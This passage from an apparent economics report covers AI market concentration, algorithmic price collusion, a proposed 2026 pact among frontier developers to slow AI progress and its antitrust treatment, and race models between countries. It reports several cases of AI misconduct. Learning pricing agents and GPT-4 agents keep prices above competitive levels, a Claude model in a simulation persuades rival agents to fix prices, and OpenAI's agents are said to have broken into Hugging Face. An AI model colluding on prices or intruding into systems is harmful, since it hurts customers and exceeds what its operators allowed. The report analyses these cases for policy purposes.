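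where m is the cost of producing one more unit in the AI sector, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after AI. The three parts capture cheaper production, the variety of products and national income. (Athey and Scott Morton print F/(F + φ) in place of N₁/N₀, which leaves out the effect of national income on the number of firms.)

Firms can refuse AI and hire people instead, which limits what the monopolist can charge. Hiring people gets cheaper as other firms adopt AI, because displaced workers accept lower wages. The monopolist usually sets its fees at the highest level that firms will still accept.

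Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose there are two unskilled workers for every skilled one, people spend half their income on each sector, and σ is 5. In services, the two kinds of worker are fairly easy to substitute for each other and together earn equal shares of the sector's income. Without AI, each unit of output in the other sector takes 0.2 skilled workers and 0.8 unskilled ones. AI costs its supplier about a seventh of the wages it replaces. Neither sector exports anything, so assume that the supplier takes its payment in services. Solving the model gives these changes compared with having no AI:

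| | Unskilled real wage | Skilled real wage | National real income | Firms in the AI sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sold at cost | −26% | +152% | +42% | +4% |
| Monopolist sets both fees | −30% | +66% | +4% | −20% |
| Usage fee capped at cost, access fee free | −39% | +91% | +1% | −86% |

Unskilled wages fall 26% even when AI is as cheap as possible. With a monopolist supplying it, they fall further, to 30% below their original level. The monopolist also takes nearly all of the country's gain. Its profit, about 19% of national income, goes abroad.

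In this example, capping only the usage fee cuts the monopolist's profit by more than half, but the monopolist responds by setting an access fee so high that most firms close, and unskilled workers end up worse off than with no regulation. Athey and Scott Morton therefore argue for regulating both fees. Even with both regulated, unskilled workers would be 26% worse off than before AI unless the government helped them move into more productive jobs.

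The second harm depends on several assumptions, most importantly that firms either adopt AI fully or not at all, so a slightly higher price brings back no jobs. In standard trade models, expensive AI helps the workers it would replace, because firms use less of it. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that an AI company concerned with stable jobs should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, while one that cares about both profit and overall welfare should charge closer to cost.

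Unskilled workers might also gain from higher fees if the service sector needed skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions. National income would fall much less if the monopolist's profits stayed in the country and reached most of its people. The model fits a country with no AI industry much better than it fits the United States.

Several companies and many open-weight models compete in 2026, so the assumption of a single supplier doesn't hold. Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models may restrain prices. Their model is better read as an estimate of what a country could lose if that competition ended. The country's bargaining position may also weaken over time, because once its call centres or translation firms close, it can't easily rebuild them when the price of AI rises.

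### When AI agents set prices

AI could also weaken competition in markets with many sellers. Shops, airlines and petrol stations already use software to set prices, and AI agents will probably take over more of this work. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2020. They put two simple learning programs in a simulated market where each unit cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices, with only the previous round's prices as input. Each program kept a table of the profit each choice had brought, usually picked the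 most profitable one and sometimes tried another at random.

The programs started with no knowledge of the market and couldn't send messages. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they settled on prices that gave them about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn, so their profits were about 44% higher than under competition. With three sellers the 85% figure fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

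The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the high price over the next few rounds. The first program lost more in the price war than it gained from its cut. Human cartels punish cheating members in the same way.

A practical weakness of this experiment is that a shop changing its prices once a day would need almost 1,400 years to complete 500,000 rounds. A company could, however, train its program in a simulation first. Hadfield and Koh also cite work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who think the programs may collude because they stop experimenting too soon. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the two researchers forced programs to try more prices.

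Language models need much less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Each agent could see past prices and sales and keep notes for itself.

The agents still charged more than competing sellers would, and how much more depended heavily on small differences in their instructions. When the researchers told the agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers told them instead that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents often mentioned the danger of a price war in their notes. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without intending to fix prices.

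Stephanie Assad and colleagues also found evidence in a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two stations, profit margins didn't change when only one adopted the software but rose when both did, by 28% in an early version of the study. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, so the exact figure is uncertain.

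Newer agents can also collude openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, persuaded its three rivals to agree on common prices, including $2.50 for standard items.

Trading experiments give more mixed results. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had groups of three agents trade a security and measured how well its price reflected its true value. On a scale where 0.5 meant that the price contained no information, the groups scored 0.73 on hard problems and 0.5 on very hard ones. More intelligent agents earned higher profits, but each agent earned less when its group was more intelligent overall. Companies may therefore pay a lot for an agent better than their rivals',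 which would give the seller of the best model a reason to offer exclusive access.

A developer that sells agents could also profit by helping its customers collude, which Hadfield and Koh call "backdoor collusion." It would sell competing shops agents that are good at keeping prices high, and the shops would pay more for that ability.

AI agents may help customers too. An agent that checks every shop's prices in seconds makes it harder for a shop to charge more than its competitors. But if the agent always chooses certain marketplaces, sellers there can raise their prices.

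### Why competition law struggles

American and European laws against price-fixing apply only when companies agree or knowingly coordinate. Two petrol stations on the same street may watch each other's signs and both keep their prices high. This is usually legal if they decide separately, because a law against it would have to require each station to ignore the other's prices.

Calvano's programs made no promises and exchanged no messages, so a prosecutor would find no agreement. Their owners may not have known that prices were above the competitive level. The vending machine emails look much more like a traditional cartel, but a court would still have to decide whether an owner who never read them was responsible. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025), a paper for the OECD, lists liability and the effects of AI agents among the questions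 that need more research.

Authorities have an easier case when rivals share a supplier. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents to them. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of recent data. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Neither the RealPage case nor the California law clearly covers two shops that separately buy the same general-purpose model and tell it to maximise profit.

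Regulators could instead test pricing agents in simulated markets and ban those that reliably keep prices high. They wouldn't need to prove an agreement, but the Fish experiment shows that changing one sentence in an agent's instructions can change the result. Online marketplaces could also show customers the cheapest sellers first. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest found that rules of this kind can lower prices even when algorithms set them, because a seller that cuts its price gains more customers. But a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices.

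### Remedies for concentration

Merger control can stop frontier developers from buying each other. American authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. By Menlo's estimates, the three largest developers alone account for 2,770 points. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the authorities presume harm if a merger in such a market adds more than 100 points. A merger between OpenAI and Google's AI business would add 1,134.

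But a company can absorb a rival without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals. Merger control also does nothing about a developer that wins the market by having the best model.

Access rules would require a leading developer to serve all customers on similar terms, or to share data and research with rivals. These rules can conflict with safety, since a strict equal-access rule might have prevented the restricted first release of Anthropic's Mythos model. But the OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour companies that are already large in fields like finance and cybersecurity. A regulator could allow a restricted release for a limited time and require the developer to explain how it chose the first users.

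Public computing lowers the cost of entry, but governments would struggle to match private spending. The OECD cites forecasts that the five largest American technology companies will invest $660 billion in 2026. A $1 billion public data centre would be about 0.15% of that. Such a centre could do more for universities and independent safety testers, who don't need to train a frontier model, than for a company trying to compete with OpenAI.

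If one supplier did win, a government could regulate it like an electricity company. In the earlier example, a developer with a billion users has costs of $65 per user, so a regulator could allow that price plus a fair return. A price of $60 would cover only the cost of serving users, and the developer would not recover the $5 billion it spent on training. The regulator would need to know what training should cost, which is difficult when the cost may triple in a year. A company that can pass on all its costs also has little reason to limit them, while price caps that are too strict could discourage companies from developing better models.

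A government can use taxes to share a monopoly's gains while leaving the monopoly in place. A tax on pure profit doesn't change the most profitable price, because a company that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. But this also means customers don't pay less. And an importing country usually can't tax a foreign developer's profits.

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing AI services that people consume, but not AI that businesses use for production. A tax on household chatbot subscriptions raises money without making factories less efficient, while a tax on all tokens or chips would also slow investment.

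Athey and Scott Morton's model suggests an exception for importing countries. If a monopolist already charges the most that firms will pay, it can't pass on a modest tax on AI use, because firms would go back to hiring people. The monopolist would have to absorb most of the tax, and the money would stay in the country. The exception disappears if several suppliers compete, since prices are then close to cost and customers would pay the tax.

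Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also consider public wealth funds and windfall clauses, in which a developer promises in advance to share extremely large profits. For a more distant future where AI systems own and accumulate resources themselves, they compare taxation to harvesting. A government that taxes less today leaves more to grow and tax later, as a forester does by cutting fewer trees, so the best rate depends on how patient people are.

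Safety requires a different tax from a profit tax, which treats a careful developer and a careless one the same if they earn the same amount. *Transformative AI*, a set of slides for the Bank of England (Korinek, 2026), says that a tax meant to prevent harm should target that harm as directly as possible.

### Whether fewer developers would be safer

People who favour fewer developers argue that each would lose fewer customers if it spent longer testing its models, and would keep more of the benefit of its own safety research. Governments would also have fewer companies to inspect.

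The opposing argument is that a dominant developer can become too powerful to regulate. Korinek and Vipra fear that control of AI able to do all cognitive work would bring unprecedented political and economic power. Customers would have no other supplier if the developer became careless, and inspectors would have no other developer to compare it with. Competing developers can also find each other's mistakes and may try different approaches to safety.

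The effect of the number of developers on safety, if each one's risk stays the same, depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance a year of a serious accident. If the damage is proportional to the number of people using the model, the expected damage is the same whether one developer has the whole market or four have a quarter each. The single developer's accidents would be rarer but four times as large, which makes them harder to insure. If one escaped system could do catastrophic damage however few customers it had, four developers would have a 3.9% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, compared with 1% for one. Having one developer is then safer unless its chance of an accident rises about fourfold.

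Economists have had a similar debate about banks. Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks took more risks as competition reduced their profits, because they had less to lose from failure. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in 2005 that banks with less competition charge higher interest, which can push their borrowers into riskier projects. The first argument applies more easily to AI, since a profitable developer also has more to lose from a disaster. But bank failures are common enough to study, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

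Developers would also find it easier to agree if there were fewer of them, as Calvano's programs colluded more with two sellers than with four. That makes price-fixing more likely, but it would also help developers agree on a slower and safer pace if they wanted one.

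## An agreement among rival developers to slow down

Competitors that agree to limit supply form a cartel, which economists usually want the law to break up. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked rival frontier developers to agree to slow their progress, which would limit what each could offer its customers. But if AI development endangers third parties, competing developers go faster than a social planner would choose, and an agreement to slow down could leave society better off.

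### From an essay to a lawsuit

The idea predated September. Earlier in the year, the Anthropic Institute wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or briefly pause frontier AI development. Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and members of Congress proposed exemptions in June and July.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and gave two reasons for slowing down: that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit outside inspectors, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic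 governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Only the second step requires an agreement between competitors, and it was the reason for the antitrust waiver that Treasury Secretary Bessent mistook for a liability exemption. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not propose to halt training. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

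*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers compete to buy, had publicly opposed slowing down.

Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said that his company would not hold off until Congress passed a law or granted an antitrust waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

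On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulation would keep new competitors out. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and did not directly name Anthropic. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

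On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want damages of three times the loss they can prove and a court order against the agreement.

The complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses, and it does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Stan reports that it describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and OpenAI's response as the acceptance, and it cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that reasoning, companies with doubts about a safety agreement will have a reason not to ask the government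 about it in public.

At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The administration was no more receptive to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. It described the exemption they wanted as "broad", whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

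In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, inspectors inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. On 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wanted to pace the frontier. By then both Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted to slow down, but a private agreement to do so risked treble damages.

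### Why rivals might want a pact

Bessent had told the laboratories that they could slow down whenever they wanted. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a model to show why a developer may want everyone to slow down but still refuse to slow down alone.

In the model, n teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

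Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A little more safety is useful to a team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. It also lowers the team's chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The gain and the loss balance when 1/n = es/μ, so each team chooses

s = μ/(ne),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

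If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would cut its own safety and overtake it. With μ at 1, these rules give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
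|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race can become more dangerous when teams know their own strength. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety, so stronger teams have to cut corners too. If teams also learn how strong their rivals are, the risk doesn't change at full enmity, but some of the added risk goes away at half enmity.

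Inspectors help enforce the agreement when they report that a developer has tested its model properly, but they may intensify the race if they also reveal which developer is ahead.

Two uninformed teams at full enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5 and win half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If only one team raises its safety to 1, its chance of winning falls to 12.5% and its payoff to 0.125. The risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%, because the less careful team now usually wins. If both teams raise their safety to 1, there is no disaster and each still wins half the time, so each has a payoff of 0.5. Bessent was right that a company can slow down alone, but in this model doing so halves its payoff and reduces the risk only slightly.

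A pact can help without limiting speed. If the two teams promised to share enough of the winner's gains to cut enmity from 1 to 0.5, each would choose full safety without further rules.

In the model, safety always slows a team down. Amodei argues that safety can also help a company win because talented recruits prefer responsible employers, and that rivals then copy the practices that attracted those recruits. To the extent he is right, the race is less dangerous than the table suggests, and developers have less need for an agreement.

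### Why pacts break

Each of the two teams has a reason to cheat on the pact. If one keeps its safety level at 1, the other does best by secretly lowering its own to about 0.82. This raises the cheating team's chance of winning from one half to two thirds and its payoff from 0.5 to 0.54, while the honest team's payoff falls to 0.33.

Cartels have the same problem, and an ordinary market shows how much depends on outsiders. Suppose four developers sell AI at a price of 100 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 20 to supply. If each chooses its own quantity, taking the others' as given, it supplies 16 units. If all four agree to maximise their joint profit, each supplies 10. Their profits depend on what the fourth developer does:

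| | Profit of each of the first three | Profit of the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | 256 | 256 |
| All four keep the pact | 400 | 400 |
| The fourth joins and secretly cheats | 250 | 625 |
| The fourth openly stays out | 237 | 711 |

In the last row, three developers limit their output together, and the fourth responds by producing more. The three end up slightly worse off than with no pact, while the outsider does better than in any other row, so each developer would prefer to stay out of a pact that the others sign.

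Meta could be that outsider. Hoffman (2026) writes in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Mark Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part" of an arrangement like the OPEC oil cartel. A Chinese laboratory or a start-up that builds on open weights could also be the outsider.

Ferguson's suspicion makes economic sense. Competition from outsiders limits the damage a cartel can do, so companies that want a profitable cartel would ask for permission to agree and for rules that are hard for newcomers to meet. But companies that sincerely wanted a safety pact would need the same two things, because an outsider who ignores the pact can undo it. A regulator therefore can't infer the companies' motives from their requests and has to look at what the agreement would do.

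Members also disagree about the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The leader keeps its lead if everyone improves at the same reduced rate, but followers catch up if everyone stops at the same level of capability. A company in third place may therefore support a slowdown in general but reject the terms proposed.

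Whether fear of retaliation keeps members honest depends on how soon the others notice cheating. In the four-developer market, a developer that cheats gains 225 each quarter until the others find out. If they then abandon the pact, it loses 144 each quarter compared with a pact that everyone keeps. If they notice after one quarter, the cheater is worse off overall within two more. If they notice after two years, it has gained 1,800, which takes more than three years of losses to cancel out, and in AI one developer may have won by then.

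The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that detecting cheating is the central problem for cartels, because members can offer secret discounts. Progress in AI is also easy to hide. A very large training run needs a data centre that outsiders can see and electricity that someone has to supply, but a better training method may need neither, and a company can use its best model internally without announcing it. METR's team inside Anthropic could detect some of this hidden progress but, as its redacted October assessment showed, it can't always share its evidence with outsiders.

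Many cartels last for years. In 2006, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. Some collapsed because members cheated, but new competitors and changing market conditions, both common in AI, were bigger threats. However, Amodei asks for only an extra year or two, so a pact could provide that time even if it eventually broke down.

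### When a cartel is better than competition

Antitrust law exists because cartels usually make society poorer. We can use the same market, now with many competing suppliers, to show when they don't. Competition drives the price down to the cost of 20, and customers buy 80 units. A cartel that maximises its profit supplies only 40, at a price of 60.

If AI harms nobody outside the market, society gains 3,200 under competition and 2,400 under the cartel, counting both customers and suppliers. The 800 difference is the net gain lost because the cartel prevents sales that would have been worth more to customers than they cost to supply.

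Now suppose each unit also does harm h to outsiders. The best quantity falls to 80 − h, because the last unit should be worth its full cost, including the harm. The gain from competition becomes 3,200 − 80h, and the gain from the cartel 2,400 − 40h:

| Harm per unit | Best quantity | Gain at best quantity | Gain from competition | Gain from cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 2,450 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
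| 20 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,250 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 40 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 60 | 20 | 200 | −1,600 | 0 |

Competition is better than the cartel only when the harm is below 20. At 40, the cartel supplies exactly the right amount. Above 60, even the cartel supplies so much that society would be better off with no AI.

When the harm is 40 per unit, the cartel supplies the best quantity, but only by coincidence. It supplies 40 units because that is most profitable, and it would supply the same amount if AI were harmless. A Pigouvian tax equal to the harm gives the best quantity in every row. When the harm is 40, the tax and the cartel lead to the same price and quantity, but 1,600 goes to the government under the tax and to the members under the cartel.

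The case for a cartel is also weaker if other policies work. If courts already made developers pay for the full harm of 40 per unit, competing developers would supply 40 units, which is the right amount. A cartel facing the same damages would supply only 20, and the gain would fall from 800 to 600. An antitrust exemption therefore makes more sense for harms that liability can't cover, such as a catastrophe larger than a developer can pay for.

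The analogy leaves out a great deal. Amodei wants to limit how fast models improve, not how many people use them, and a slower pace delays cures as well as accidents. The harm from each unit of AI also varies with how carefully developers work, and a pact could make them less careful. Rivals that no longer fear losing customers to a safer product might agree, openly or tacitly, to skip expensive tests.

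Two antitrust cases against carmakers are warnings about agreements among rivals. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The three companies had met to discuss technical matters, including the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, so technical meetings between rivals do not necessarily benefit the public.

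A pact could also raise prices without slowing research. Customers would notice higher subscription fees, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a laboratory had slowed down. Developers that want a cartel's profits without slowing their research would therefore agree on prices. Any antitrust exemption should at least forbid price agreements.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the effects on competition. Lawfare cites a coordinated pause among frontier developers as a hard case. A court might see it as a plain agreement to limit output and rule it illegal without considering its effects on competition.

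Even under the rule of reason, the companies couldn't rely on the table above. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public with unsafe buildings and bridges.

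That is close to Amodei's argument about a race to the bottom. The Court rejected the society's defence without deciding whether bidding made buildings less safe. It held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry that wants an exemption should ask Congress for one.

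In economic terms, the Court refused to consider h. A judge who followed the case strictly would reject a pact that limited output to 40 even if the harm were 40 and the pact were ideal. The refusal has a practical justification, since almost any cartel can claim that low prices lead to dangerous work, and a court that had to measure the danger each time would allow many ordinary cartels.

Antitrust law can still allow some safety agreements if the companies show that the agreements help competition. Suppose hospitals avoid AI because they can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A common test that lets them compare models could increase sales and make developers compete on safety. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models would be easier to defend for the same reason. An agreement not to train a more capable model until spring is much harder to defend, because its purpose is to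 stop the companies from competing.

The plaintiffs in *Buist* have difficulties too, because they have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down and did not each decide to do so separately. They also have to show a loss, and six days after the essay few customers could have received a worse product because of it. Lehane's statement that the companies had been working together for weeks helps the plaintiffs prove an agreement, but only if that work included the pace of development and not just safety research.

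One view at a US Chamber of Commerce panel in November 2026 was that weighing safety against competition exceeds the antitrust agencies' expertise. The agencies do have little experience with the question. Their economists can estimate how a merger affects prices, but to approve a pause they would have to judge how likely a model is to escape its developers' control and how much six months of research would help. This is a good reason to give the decision to officials who understand the technology, rather than to the companies, which have the expertise but also receive the profits.

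### The exemptions before Congress

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would create an antitrust exemption, which the Supreme Court said only Congress can do. It would cover agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if their exclusive purpose is to reduce certain security risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval.

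In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement, but would have to show that it would probably increase security risks overall. Risks might rise if American companies paused while a Chinese laboratory overtook them.

Google supported the bill, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), which quotes the company's praise for clear rules on sharing threat intelligence.

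The bill's focus on a pact's purpose is a mistake economically, because whether a pact makes society better off depends on its effects. If the harm is 10 per unit, developers sincerely trying to protect the public would still do damage by cutting output to 40. If the harm is 40 per unit, a pact could be ideal even though its members also hoped for higher profits, but the bill wouldn't protect it. The Attorney General can object that a pact increases risk, but not that it reduces risk slightly while causing an enormous loss from delayed benefits.

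The bill also leaves gaps. As worded, its ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies to exchanges of information but not to agreements to slow down. A slowdown agreement that fixed prices would still fail the test of purpose, but an explicit ban would be safer. The notices would stay secret, so customers might never learn what the companies had agreed. The bill also sets no end date for a slowdown and doesn't require anyone to check that it is happening.

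A proposal by Representative Bob Latta, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is narrower. It covers the exchange of information to coordinate a delay but doesn't mention agreements to delay. Companies would have to notify both the FTC and the Attorney General, and either could remove the protection by finding that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That would bring back much of the uncertainty that an exemption is supposed to end, and it would have the FTC make a judgement that the agency's critics think it can't make.

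### Other ways to slow down

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. The main alternatives differ in who they bind and whom they protect:

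| Route | Who sets the pace | Does it bind companies that refuse? | Does it protect against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | The companies | No | No |
| Senate bill | The companies, after notice | No | Yes, if they prove their purpose |
| Safety standard | A standards body | Only if customers or the law require it | No |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | The companies, with officials' approval | No | Yes, if they follow its terms |
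| Pace set by law | The government | Yes | Yes, for what the law requires |

Agency guidance is the quickest option. Before it asked for a waiver, Anthropic had asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan and say whether it currently intends to challenge that plan. Guidance would help with uncontroversial work, such as warning rivals about an attack. But customers and state governments can still sue over a plan that the department has approved, so guidance would not have prevented *Buist*.

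Standard-setting suits the first half of Amodei's second step better than the second half. Developers could agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, and each could release its model as soon as it passed. Unlike a uniform speed limit, the standard would slow careless companies more than careful ones.

An agreement on shared standards also gives established companies a chance to exclude newcomers. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety body with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to what they did. Frontier developers could do something similar by writing a test that only a company with a billion-dollar computing budget can afford to run. A standards body with independent testers and open-weight developers among its voting members would be harder for established companies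 to capture.

The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no approach less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. The Act would provide the supervision that the U.S. Senate bill lacks, but an administration that calls the idea "moat-digging" is unlikely to use it.

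A pace set by law would solve the most problems. Developers would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement, and American antitrust law protects their right to lobby for that rule together. The rule would also bind Meta and any other company that refused to sign a pact, so nobody could gain by staying out. Officials could adjust the limit in response to new evidence, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. If the government sold the right to exceed it, the gains from scarcity could go to the public.

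The government would still have to know roughly how harmful faster progress is and detect violations that rivals and inspectors find hard to see. Companies would lobby over the level of the limit, and Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would fully apply. A rule that applies only above a high level of capability or spending would partly address that worry, since most start-ups would never reach that level. An American law also can't slow a laboratory in China, so how strict it could safely be depends partly on whether governments can reach their own agreement.

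## Agreements between countries on advanced AI

The last step of Amodei's plan was an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments. Companies that can't trust each other can ask a government to turn their agreement into law, but no higher authority can enforce an agreement between governments. If China or the United States signed a treaty and then secretly trained a forbidden model, no court could force it to stop. A country can also refuse to sign, or sign and later withdraw.

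An agreement between countries has to be self-enforcing, which means that each country prefers to keep it even with no higher authority to enforce it. Economists worked out most of the theory of such agreements for environmental treaties and have only recently applied it to AI.

### When two countries race

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI carefully or accelerates by moving resources away from safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later.

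If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss of c from a disaster such as losing control of the AI.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. A disaster would cost each country 200, and both governments believe that accelerating creates a 5% chance of one, so c is 10. These are the payoffs, with country 1's first:

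| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Whatever country 2 does, country 1 does better by accelerating: it gets 70 instead of 60, or 50 instead of 30. The same is true for country 2, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have had 60 if they had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

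(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the risk. In the example it is 20.

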